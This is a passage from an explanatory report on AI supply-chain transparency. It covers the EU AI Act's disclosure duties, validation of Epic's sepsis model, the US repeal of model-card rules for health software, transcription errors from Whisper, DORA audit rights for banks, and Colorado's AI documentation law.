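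A third party, such as an independent auditor, could examine the laboratory's training data and the model's internal activity, then tell the toolmaker why the Polish CVs scored differently without revealing either. Schnurr says the parties can arrange this by contract. It is less clear whether sending information only to a regulator would be enough, because Article 25(4) is meant to help the toolmaker, and he thinks official guidance would have to establish when it was. Such disclosure might not help the toolmaker much anyway, since an official's assurance that the laboratory manages its data well would not explain why the tool shortlists fewer Polish applicants.

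*Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, suggests another approach, modelling disclosure along the AI supply chain on pretrial discovery in American courts. In discovery, the parties to a lawsuit must give each other relevant evidence even if it is confidential, but a judge can issue a protective order that restricts who may see a trade secret and how they may use it.

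In recruitment, such a procedure might begin with the toolmaker asking the laboratory for the results of its tests on CVs. If the laboratory objected, a neutral person would decide whether the toolmaker needed the results to comply with the Act. That person could let only an outside expert read them, or forbid the toolmaker to use them to develop its own model. The laboratory could then cite secrecy to negotiate the conditions of access, but secrecy alone would not justify a refusal.

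The procedure needs someone with the authority to decide, and Article 25 names nobody. Discovery is also slow and expensive, which would suit a large laboratory better than a small toolmaker. A contract could provide a cheaper version by naming an arbitrator in advance and setting a deadline of a few weeks. Casper and colleagues proposed a procedure for disputes over auditors' requests, so a single body might be able to handle both kinds of dispute.

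### Guidelines and model terms

The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for agreements under Article 25(4) and requires it to publish any such terms free of charge. Punzi and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had not recommended any, and none appear to have followed by early December. The Commission has also promised guidelines, including one set on responsibilities along the value chain and another on substantial modification (EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces its list). Neither set seems to have been published, even in draft.

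The Commission has made more progress on defining which systems are high-risk. It released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), which can help a firm decide whether the rules cover its product. Whether they cover a recruitment tool is rarely in doubt. Its maker will find it harder to determine what it can demand from the model provider.

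The closest thing to an official contract is a set of EU model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Lawyers drafted them with the Commission's support and published them in September 2023, before the Act was final. A revised version followed in 2025. The version for high-risk systems covers much the same subjects as the Act, including risk management, data, record-keeping and accuracy. Punzi and colleagues see the clauses as an emerging framework that could make negotiations between model suppliers and integrators less unequal.

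The clauses apply one step further down the chain, however. If a city council used them to buy the recruitment tool, the toolmaker would be making the promises, perhaps about data it had never seen. It would then need matching promises from the laboratory, which the clauses do not bind. The toolmaker could still use the clauses as a checklist of what it has to obtain from the laboratory to keep its promises to the council. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association, also offers sample clauses for dividing responsibilities under the Act.

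Many toolmakers will have to negotiate before any official terms exist. A two-year supply contract signed in January 2027 would still be running when the duties begin that December. Even if it builds on a bare model, the toolmaker could ask for the three items in the amended paragraph 2, along with notice of new versions, access to relevant logs and a named contact for incidents. If the laboratory refused, the toolmaker could still choose another model.

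## American hospitals and the disclosure rule for clinical prediction software

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic trained the model and built it into the record, so it was both upstream provider and integrator. The hospitals were deployers. They could see the scores but not how the model produced them, and a hospital that didn't test the model itself had to rely on Epic's figures.

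### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the alert level the researchers chose, the model flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those alerts were false.

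The study's main measure was discrimination, or how well the scores separate patients who get sepsis from those who don't. Researchers usually express this as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

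Both results could be correct. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and they are a poor guide to when the illness began. A test based on them can count a warning as correct even if it came after doctors had started treatment. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

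Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before relying on the model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Tuning the alert level would have helped Michigan choose between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC, which already accounts for every possible alert level.

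Epic could more fairly have objected that Michigan was only one hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital could therefore match Epic's figures, but it could not know in advance whether it would.

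### The second version

Epic released a replacement in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the main changes. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while the second is trained on data from each hospital's past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test, covering 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems that had all fine-tuned the model on local data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the results were broadly in line with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers got that range from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees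 in February 2025.

The results still varied a great deal between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients. The share of flagged patients who really had sepsis, called the positive predictive value (PPV), ran from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. This figure depends on the patients as well as on the model:

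$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1 - c)(1 - p)}$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ is the specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag) and $p$ is the share of patients with sepsis. At Michigan, $s = 0.60$, $c = 0.83$ and $p = 0.041$, which gives a PPV of 13%. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had a sepsis rate of only 1.8%. If it had taken Michigan's sensitivity and specificity from a document and put its own rate into the formula, it would have expected a PPV of 6%. The actual PPV was 20%, about three times that estimate, because the model's specificity at MetroHealth was 96%.

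Another limitation is easy to disclose but hard for a hospital to guess. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour, without a blood count, so they had no reliable score before the illness began. At Emory the share was 10%. The study excluded these patients from its accuracy figures, so the figures overstate how well the model warns of sepsis across all patients. A hospital that knew of the restriction could calculate its own share from its records in an afternoon.

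Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first. The Michigan results had been public for four years by then. Some of the organisations that kept the first version may have tested it and found that it worked for them, and others may have lacked the staff to train and check a new one. But the second version did better on every measure at all four sites, so publishing a model's weakness evidently doesn't ensure that hospitals act on it.

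### The 31 source attributes

The US government could make developers disclose such facts through its certification of health-record software, which is run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's data-sharing programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use it.

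The HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, added a requirement that, from January 2025, developers of software that comes with a predictive tool make 31 "source attributes" available to users. People in the industry call the result a model card. The table groups the attributes as ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) does.

| Subject | Items | What a hospital could learn | Could the developer mark it "not available"? |
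|---|---|---|---|
| Output and funding | 4 | Who made the tool, who paid for it, what the score means | No |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; the tool's role in the decision | No |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | No |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data included, and whether they resemble the hospital's | No |
| Fairness in development | 2 | What the developer did to reduce bias | No |
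| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where and how | Yes |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data; studies of patients' health | Only for outside data and health studies |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often the developer rechecks validity and fairness; results in local data | Only for local results |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer revises and corrects the tool | Yes |

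This is much closer to what a user needs than the packet EU law requires for general-purpose models, which contains no test results. The last five groups, with 17 items, concern validation or fairness. But 11 of the 31 items could be left blank as long as the software marked them as blank, and those 11 include everything a study like the one at Michigan would supply. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, likewise lists external validation as information to provide "when available". The rule did not require anyone to run an external test. A marked blank is still useful, because a hospital that sees one knows it would be the first to check.

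The card might also not have revealed what caused the first model's problems. Its item on inputs covered personal characteristics such as race, age and social circumstances, so a developer could have completed it without mentioning antibiotics. The validity figures would have been more informative if the developer had explained how it defined sepsis, because a hospital's own doctors could then have objected to the use of billing codes.

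Who had to fill in the card depended on who supplied the tool. The record developer had to do it for its own tools and for any third party's tool that it offered as part of its software, which gave it a reason to demand the facts from that third party. If a hospital bought a tool elsewhere and connected it to the record, the software only had to provide somewhere to enter the attributes. The toolmaker held no certificate and owed the hospital nothing under the rule. ONC considered requiring the software to show clearly when another party's attributes were missing but decided against it, as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. The rule therefore worked best when the record developer had made the tool itself.

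The rule defined a predictive tool as one that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. ONC's clarifications to *Decision support interventions* leave developers to decide which tools meet this definition and state that the agency doesn't assess particular products.

### How many hospitals test locally

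The best-known survey evidence predates the disclosure duty. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses hospitals' answers from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from the company that made their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. The answers are self-reported, and a "check" could range from a brief look at a dashboard to a study like Michigan's.

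A hospital can test a model locally without access to its weights. It can run the model for a few months, store the scores without showing them to staff, and compare them with the patients who later developed sepsis. The main obstacle is collecting enough cases. If 2% of a hospital's patients get sepsis, it needs about 5,000 stays to collect 100 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 60% would then be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A small rural hospital might need more than a year to reach 5,000 stays.

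Fairness is even harder for a single hospital to test. Michigan had only 45 Hispanic patients with sepsis in four months. Its estimate of sensitivity for that group would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the hospital could easily miss a serious gap. Wong and colleagues found no major unfairness at any of their four sites after adjusting for differences in how common sepsis was between groups. A developer that pooled results from its customers could test fairness much more reliably than any one hospital, which is a good reason to require fairness results from the developer and let each hospital set its own alert levels.

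There is less evidence on who read the cards. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rule's repeal, reports that ONC says clinicians rarely opened them during care. This is plausible, since a nurse with a deteriorating patient has no time to read about training data. But it leaves out the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys and keeps. They are the most important readers, because one reading by a committee could affect every patient in the hospital.

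### The repeal

ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would abolish the model cards. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet issued under the agency's former name, proposes to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and to drop the model card requirements entirely. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a law firm's summary, gives two reasons for dropping the cards: nobody had shown that they were clinically useful, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

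According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. HealthLeaders told hospital executives in *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026) that removing the cards would make their own oversight of AI more important.

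ONC published the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had dropped much of its plan and removed only 14 criteria, but it still repealed the requirement for the cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also repeals the duties to manage a predictive tool's risks and to keep both the risk practices and the attributes under review. The cards remain compulsory until the repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

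ONC gives three reasons besides the unread cards. First, it considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Second, it says the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Third, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, predicts that cheaper certification will attract new competitors and give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health records, welcomed several of the changes without singling out the cards.

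The argument about the FDA is weak for many of the decision tools inside health records, because they fall outside the agency's device review. The savings are hard to weigh because ONC's estimate of $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value, covers the whole rule, and the cards account for only part of it. The estimate is of developers' savings, but if each of the 95 organisations using Epic's second sepsis model now asks separately for the same 31 facts, Epic has to deal with 95 requests for a document it has already written. More competition would help hospitals too, but a hospital choosing between five sepsis tools needs comparable test results more than a hospital with no choice does.

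The fields left blank on the cards give ONC a better argument. A card with no external validation, filled in by a company that decides for itself whether the rule applies, could become a formality that reassures people without informing them. That would justify requiring fewer and better items, such as the definition of the outcome, results at several named hospitals and the known failures. The risk management duty was separate from displaying the cards, so clinicians not reading them is no reason to drop it.

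*HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that the health sector wanted the government's help in evaluating AI tools. A week after the final rule, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) described a paper by the American Medical Association that recommends separate responsibilities for developers, health organisations and physicians. As a professional association, it cannot make a software company hand over its test results.

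From 28 December, hospitals will have to rely on contracts to get this information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to ask for them again with each model update. A large hospital group may succeed, but a small hospital that has spent years moving its records to one system cannot credibly threaten to leave over a missing fairness figure. Any hospital can at least save copies of the existing cards before the duty ends, to compare with the next version.

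Nonalgorithmic also recommends recording every alert that staff override, and cites a Medicare trial in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not ($22/38$). These may not all have been software errors, because it is sensible to send doubtful cases to a person. But the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on refused treatments, and without a record of overrides nobody could tell how much the results depended on human review.

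### Whisper and the invented sentences

Medical transcription involves a longer chain. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model, and published its weights in 2022. Nabla, which sells software to clinicians, fine-tuned Whisper on medical language and built a product that transcribes consultations and drafts the notes. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using Nabla's product, according to an Associated Press investigation.

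Whisper produces the text that best fits the sound, and it can produce fluent text even when there is little sound. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it on recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. The transcripts of about 1% of the audio segments contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these invented passages harmful, for example because they added violence or false facts about a person. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

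At a rate of 1% per segment, the chance of at least one invention in a consultation of 50 segments would be $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster around silences and particular speakers, so fewer consultations would be affected, and some of those would contain several inventions. The 1% rate comes from 2023 tests of Whisper on interviews, not from any medical product, so it cannot serve as an error rate for what hospitals use today.

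In Whisper's model card, OpenAI had warned that transcripts may include words nobody said, and recommended against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". This gave Nabla more information about what to look for than most integrators get, but hospitals would receive it only if Nabla passed it on. The HTI-1 card probably would not have filled the gap, because a transcript is hard to describe as a prediction or a recommendation, and the developer would have decided whether it counted as one anyway.

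Nabla said it knew that Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. Because Whisper's weights are public, Nabla could test for this by keeping one version fixed, running it on consultations with long pauses, and having people compare the transcripts with the audio. It could also cut out silences before transcription, or run a second recogniser and flag sentences that only one of the two produced.

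The hospital's position was worse because Nabla's product deleted the recordings, which the company said was for data safety. A doctor could still correct a note from memory, but an invented sentence about a plausible symptom is easy to miss at the end of a long day, and nobody could check it against the audio later. Deletion protects patients' privacy, so a hospital would not want to keep every recording, but it could ask patients for permission to keep a sample for a few weeks. About 1,600 segments would be enough to measure an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, provided the sample included patients who speak slowly.

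## Banks and their legal right to inspect technology suppliers

Banks in the EU have a law that sets many of the terms for getting information from their technology suppliers, while American hospitals will soon have to bargain for facts about their prediction software. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It also covers their suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT), including cloud services and rented software. Lawmakers wrote it to keep finance running through cyberattacks and breakdowns. A hosted language model falls under DORA because it is a digital service that the bank uses continuously. One reason for the focus on suppliers is that third parties cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report under the Act (Walker, 2026, *Third parties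 cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### What the contract must contain

DORA requires a bank to have a written contract containing certain terms with any ICT supplier it uses. Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) reproduces the legal text, and The Art of Service summarizes it. Some terms are required in every ICT contract, and others only in contracts for a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure or defective performance would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or compliance with financial law.

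| Subject | What the contract must provide | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Access, inspection and audit | Unrestricted rights for the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor | Critical functions |
| Performance | Precise targets that let the bank detect and correct a shortfall | Critical functions |
| Notice | Reports of developments that could seriously affect the service | Critical functions |
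| Subcontracting | Whether the supplier may subcontract, and on what conditions | All ICT contracts |
| Incident help | Assistance free or at a price fixed in advance | All ICT contracts |
| Exit | Return of the bank's data in a usable form | All ICT contracts |
| Exit | A transition period in which the service continues while the bank moves elsewhere | Critical functions |

The supplier cannot use other clauses to narrow the audit right. If an inspection would affect other customers, for example because their data sits on the same servers, the bank and supplier can agree on another form of assurance. Under Article 28 (reproduced in Springlex, 2022), the bank decides in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and which areas to examine.

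Under a separate EU regulation of 2025, a subcontractor that provides part of a critical service must give the bank and its supervisor the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the supplier does. The supplier must also tell the bank in advance about important changes to its subcontracting, and the bank can end the contract if the supplier makes them despite its objection. Supervisors had also drafted a duty for banks to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission rejected it in January 2025, saying it went beyond what DORA allowed.

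### Pooled audits and certificates

A cloud company with thousands of financial customers could not receive separate audit teams from all of them. A regulation supplementing DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2024), therefore lets banks share the work. In a pooled audit, several customers of one supplier agree on what to examine, send a joint team or hire an outside auditor, and all receive the findings. If 40 banks each needed 30 working days to audit the same data centre, a joint audit that took twice as long would replace 1,200 days with 60. European banks and insurers have audited Amazon's and Google's cloud services this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

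A bank can also use certificates, or audit reports that the supplier commissioned. It must check that they are up to date, that the auditor is competent, and that they cover the systems it depends on and test whether the controls work. It must be able to ask for a wider scope in future, and it must not rely on these documents alone over time. An information security certificate, for example, might show that a cloud company controls who can access its systems. It would not show whether a language model states interest rates correctly, and no certificate for that kind of accuracy is as widely accepted.

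### A bank that writes to borrowers with a language model

Suppose a bank in Ireland buys a program that drafts letters telling borrowers why the bank refused them a loan or what they must pay if they are in arrears. The program's vendor, the integrator, uses a language model that it accesses through a cloud company and that a separate laboratory trained. The program doesn't decide who gets credit, so the AI Act probably does not treat it as high-risk, and the duty to cooperate with makers of high-risk systems would not apply.

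Before it can claim an audit right, the bank has to decide whether the function is critical or important. The letters could qualify because a wrong letter about arrears can break consumer credit law, and DORA's definition includes defective performance as well as failure. The bank could also argue that they don't qualify, because staff could write them by hand during an outage. That would save it work, but it would lose its legal entitlement to audit. Suppose the bank decides that the letters are important.

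| Supplier | How the bank reaches it | Security and continuity | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product vendor | Its own contract | Backups, staff access, past incidents | Instructions to the model, test letters, customers' complaints |
| Cloud company | Rights passed on through the vendor, usually by pooled audit or certificate | Data centre security, outages, recovery tests | Which version ran, and perhaps changes to routers and filters |
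| Laboratory | Rights passed on if it runs the model; uncertain if it only supplied the weights | Protection of customers' data, plans for a breakdown | Test records and known weaknesses, if the audit extends to them |

Whether the laboratory counts as a subcontractor depends on who runs the model. If the vendor sends requests to the laboratory's servers, the laboratory is a subcontractor and the bank's rights should extend to it. If the cloud company runs a copy of the weights, the laboratory could argue that it supplied a component and provides no continuing service to the bank, though regular updates would weaken that argument. The bank would also have to persuade the vendor, which may be a small customer of both the laboratory and the cloud company, to obtain the clauses on its behalf.

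Even a successful audit could miss errors that matter to borrowers. Suppose a tool drafts 20,000 letters to borrowers a month and states the wrong amount in one of every 200. Auditors could confirm that the service meets its contractual target of 99.9% availability and has good passwords and working backups, without finding the 100 wrong letters it produces each month.

DORA lets the bank address this through the contract, which must include precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets. The Act does not limit these targets to speed and availability. The bank could require that no more than one letter in 500 state a wrong amount, measured on a fixed set of cases that the vendor reruns for each new model version. To show with 95% confidence that the true error rate was below that limit, the bank would need about 1,500 test letters with no errors. The supplementary regulation also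 gives the bank a right to test ICT systems, which it could cite when asking for the queries.

The laboratory's own test records are harder to get. The bank could argue that it needs them to monitor the performance of an important service. The laboratory could reply that the records describe a model it sells to everyone, not the service this bank receives. DORA never mentions model weights, training data or evaluation results, so access to them would depend on how broadly a court or supervisor read the word "unrestricted". A bank would do better to have the contract name the records it wants.

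### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

DORA also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets supervise some suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began with registers in which financial companies list their ICT contracts, then judged how much the financial system depends on each supplier and how easily its customers could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical.

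The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the EU therefore supervises Amazon, which hosts the model, but not Anthropic, which develops it. Google is a partial exception because it trains the Gemini models and sells them through its designated cloud business.

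At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the scheme. DORA allows a supplier to apply for designation, and an AI developer might prefer one official inspector to hundreds of separate questionnaires from banks.

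Each designated company has a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If the company refuses to supply information or admit inspectors, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The overseer cannot fine a company for rejecting a recommendation, but it can publicise the refusal, and national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service as a last resort. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control this gives European regulators over cloud providers.

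The overseer assesses the quality of a supplier's services as well as their security and continuity, so its assessment could include a model's errors. The assessment would still concern the supplier as a whole. If an overseer discovered that a laboratory never tests its model on letters about debt, sharing that finding would help every bank, but the Irish bank would still have to check its own letters.

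### What American supervisors expect for vendors' models

In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance applied the same principles to vendors' products as to a bank's own models, even when the bank could not fully inspect what it bought. Banks were expected to obtain evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the model, along with test results and a clear account of the model's limitations. If the vendor withheld its code, the bank was to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs changed, and on comparing the model with others. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

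The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. It still says that validating vendor models is important, and that sound practice includes understanding a model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring it continuously. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison, calls this a lighter touch and notes that the guidance no longer explicitly requires a contingency plan for vendor models.

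If a vendor keeps the workings of its model secret, the main test left to a bank is outcome analysis, which compares predictions with what later happened. Suppose a vendor's credit model predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default, and 280 do. Chance alone would usually move the number by about 14 either way, so the model almost certainly underestimates defaults among this bank's customers. Without seeing the formula, the bank can raise the vendor's predictions by 40% until it has an explanation.

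The method works poorly for the letters. A loan is eventually repaid or defaults, but no later event shows that a letter misstated a borrower's rights unless she notices and complains, so somebody has to grade the letters.

The guidance doesn't cover such a tool anyway. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. Banks have to determine the controls for the excluded kinds through their general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the guidance is expected to be most relevant to organisations with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance is also unenforceable. A bank that ignores it will face no "supervisory criticism" for that alone, although supervisors can still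 act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic AI. It calls AI in general "super intelligence", a term the US government adopted in an executive order that autumn. The framework lists 16 components, including vendor risk, testing and operational resilience (OCC, 2026). Checks may vary with a bank's reliance on outside or continuously updated models (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). But the framework sets no expectations for banks (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). An American bank can therefore largely anticipate what an examiner might ask about its letter-writing tool, but it has no specific list of what to obtain from the laboratory that supplies the underlying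 model.

State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk levels that examiners may use.

American supervisors can also examine some suppliers directly. According to its cybersecurity report, the OCC (2026) examines certain services provided to banks under the Bank Service Company Act, often jointly with the other banking agencies. The Act covers preparing and mailing notices, so this power could plausibly extend to a vendor whose program writes to borrowers. It is less certain to extend to the laboratory that developed the vendor's underlying model.

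### Whether banks can use their rights

European supervisors do not appear to have published how many audits banks have carried out under DORA, or how many suppliers refused one. The pooled audits of cloud companies show that some institutions use their rights, but they provide little evidence about small banks or about suppliers with less experience of financial regulation than Amazon.

In November 2024 someone submitted a question to the EU authorities saying that Finnish telecom operators could not agree to give customers access to information about their services, because national law on electronic communications forbade it. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, lists the question as "rejected" (*DORA 134*, 2024), so the entry gives banks no official answer on what to do when a supplier says another law prevents compliance.

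For small banks, the better evidence comes from the United States. In its request for comments, *Bank Activities* (2025), the OCC asked community banks about the main barriers they face in dealing with the companies that run their core systems and other essential services. The request shows official concern, but it doesn't measure how often banks fail to get what they need. In May 2026, in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), trade groups urged supervisors to recognise the realities of bargaining power, to confirm that banks need not directly manage their suppliers' suppliers, and to support certification. Banks have an interest in lighter duties, but the complaint about bargaining power is plausible because a small bank, like a small hospital, cannot easily switch its core system.

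DORA reduces this problem but does not remove it. Because every bank in the EU must obtain the same clauses, a supplier that wants financial customers has good reason to prepare them once and offer them to everyone. A small bank can then get terms it could not have negotiated alone. But if the supplier refuses, the legal difficulty falls mainly on the bank, which must find another supplier or run the service itself. The Act lets an independent party appointed by the supplier exercise the audit right, but only for firms with fewer than ten staff and very low turnover, so hardly any bank qualifies.

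### Should other industries copy DORA?

The case for copying DORA rests on those standard clauses. The software company with the Welsh assistant could use nearly all of them: help after an incident at a known price, notice of serious changes, a period to move elsewhere, and a right to send an auditor. They would be useful even if nobody ever inspected a laboratory, because they would replace terms that let the provider leave at short notice and disclaim the losses. A legal right of inspection also need not mean that every customer inspects separately, since DORA lets customers act jointly and a public overseer examine the largest suppliers.

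But the scheme depends on supervisors who regularly examine banks and can penalise one for a bad contract. Nobody examines small software companies like this, and a law that punished them for failing to get terms from a model provider would harm the weaker party. A version for AI should therefore bind the provider directly. It would also have to limit individual audits, because so many firms build on a popular model.

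Copying DORA unchanged would also carry over its focus on security and continuity. Providers could comply by supplying certificates that their customers file away, and inherited flaws would remain as hard to find as before. Lawmakers could correct this by adding standard clauses that require providers to disclose known weaknesses, share test results and methods, and allow customers enough queries to repeat the tests.

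Pooling would suit such tests better than it suits building inspections. If 30 small banks that used the same letter-writing product each contributed 50 difficult cases, with names removed, they would have the 1,500 letters needed to check a limit of one error in 500. At three minutes a letter, grading would take each bank two and a half hours. A bank that had changed the product's instructions would still need to test its own version, but it could start with the other banks' cases.

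## Colorado's documentation duty and the US government's purchasing terms

DORA helps only financial firms get information from their technology suppliers. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, which would have required developers to document their systems for customers in many industries. It never took effect, and a narrower law replaces it on 1 January 2027. The federal government has begun to ask for some of the same information when it buys language models.

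Suppose an integrator sells an assistant that screens applications for public benefits. The assistant sends each application and the eligibility rules to a laboratory's language model, and marks the application "probably eligible", "probably ineligible" or "needs more evidence" for a caseworker. A Colorado county and a federal agency both buy it. The model misinterprets irregular earnings more often when applicants describe them in Spanish, so the assistant wrongly marks Spanish applications "probably ineligible" more often.

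### What the 2024 Act would have given customers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people's education, jobs, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The Act mainly targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race, disability or limited English. It could well have covered the flaw in Spanish for that reason.

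A developer had to give its documentation to deployers and to other developers of the same system, a group that would include integrators. The documentation had to cover:

- foreseeable uses, known harmful uses, and how to use and monitor the system
- the types of training data, and how the developer had checked its sources for suitability and bias
- known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination, and what the developer had done about them
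- how the developer had evaluated the system's performance, and its measures against discrimination, before release
- as far as feasible, the model cards, dataset cards or other material that a deployer needed for an impact assessment.

Most deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to include any metrics used to evaluate the system. Developers had to document how they had run their tests. They were not expressly required to include the results, but a deployer could have argued that it needed those results for the assessment.

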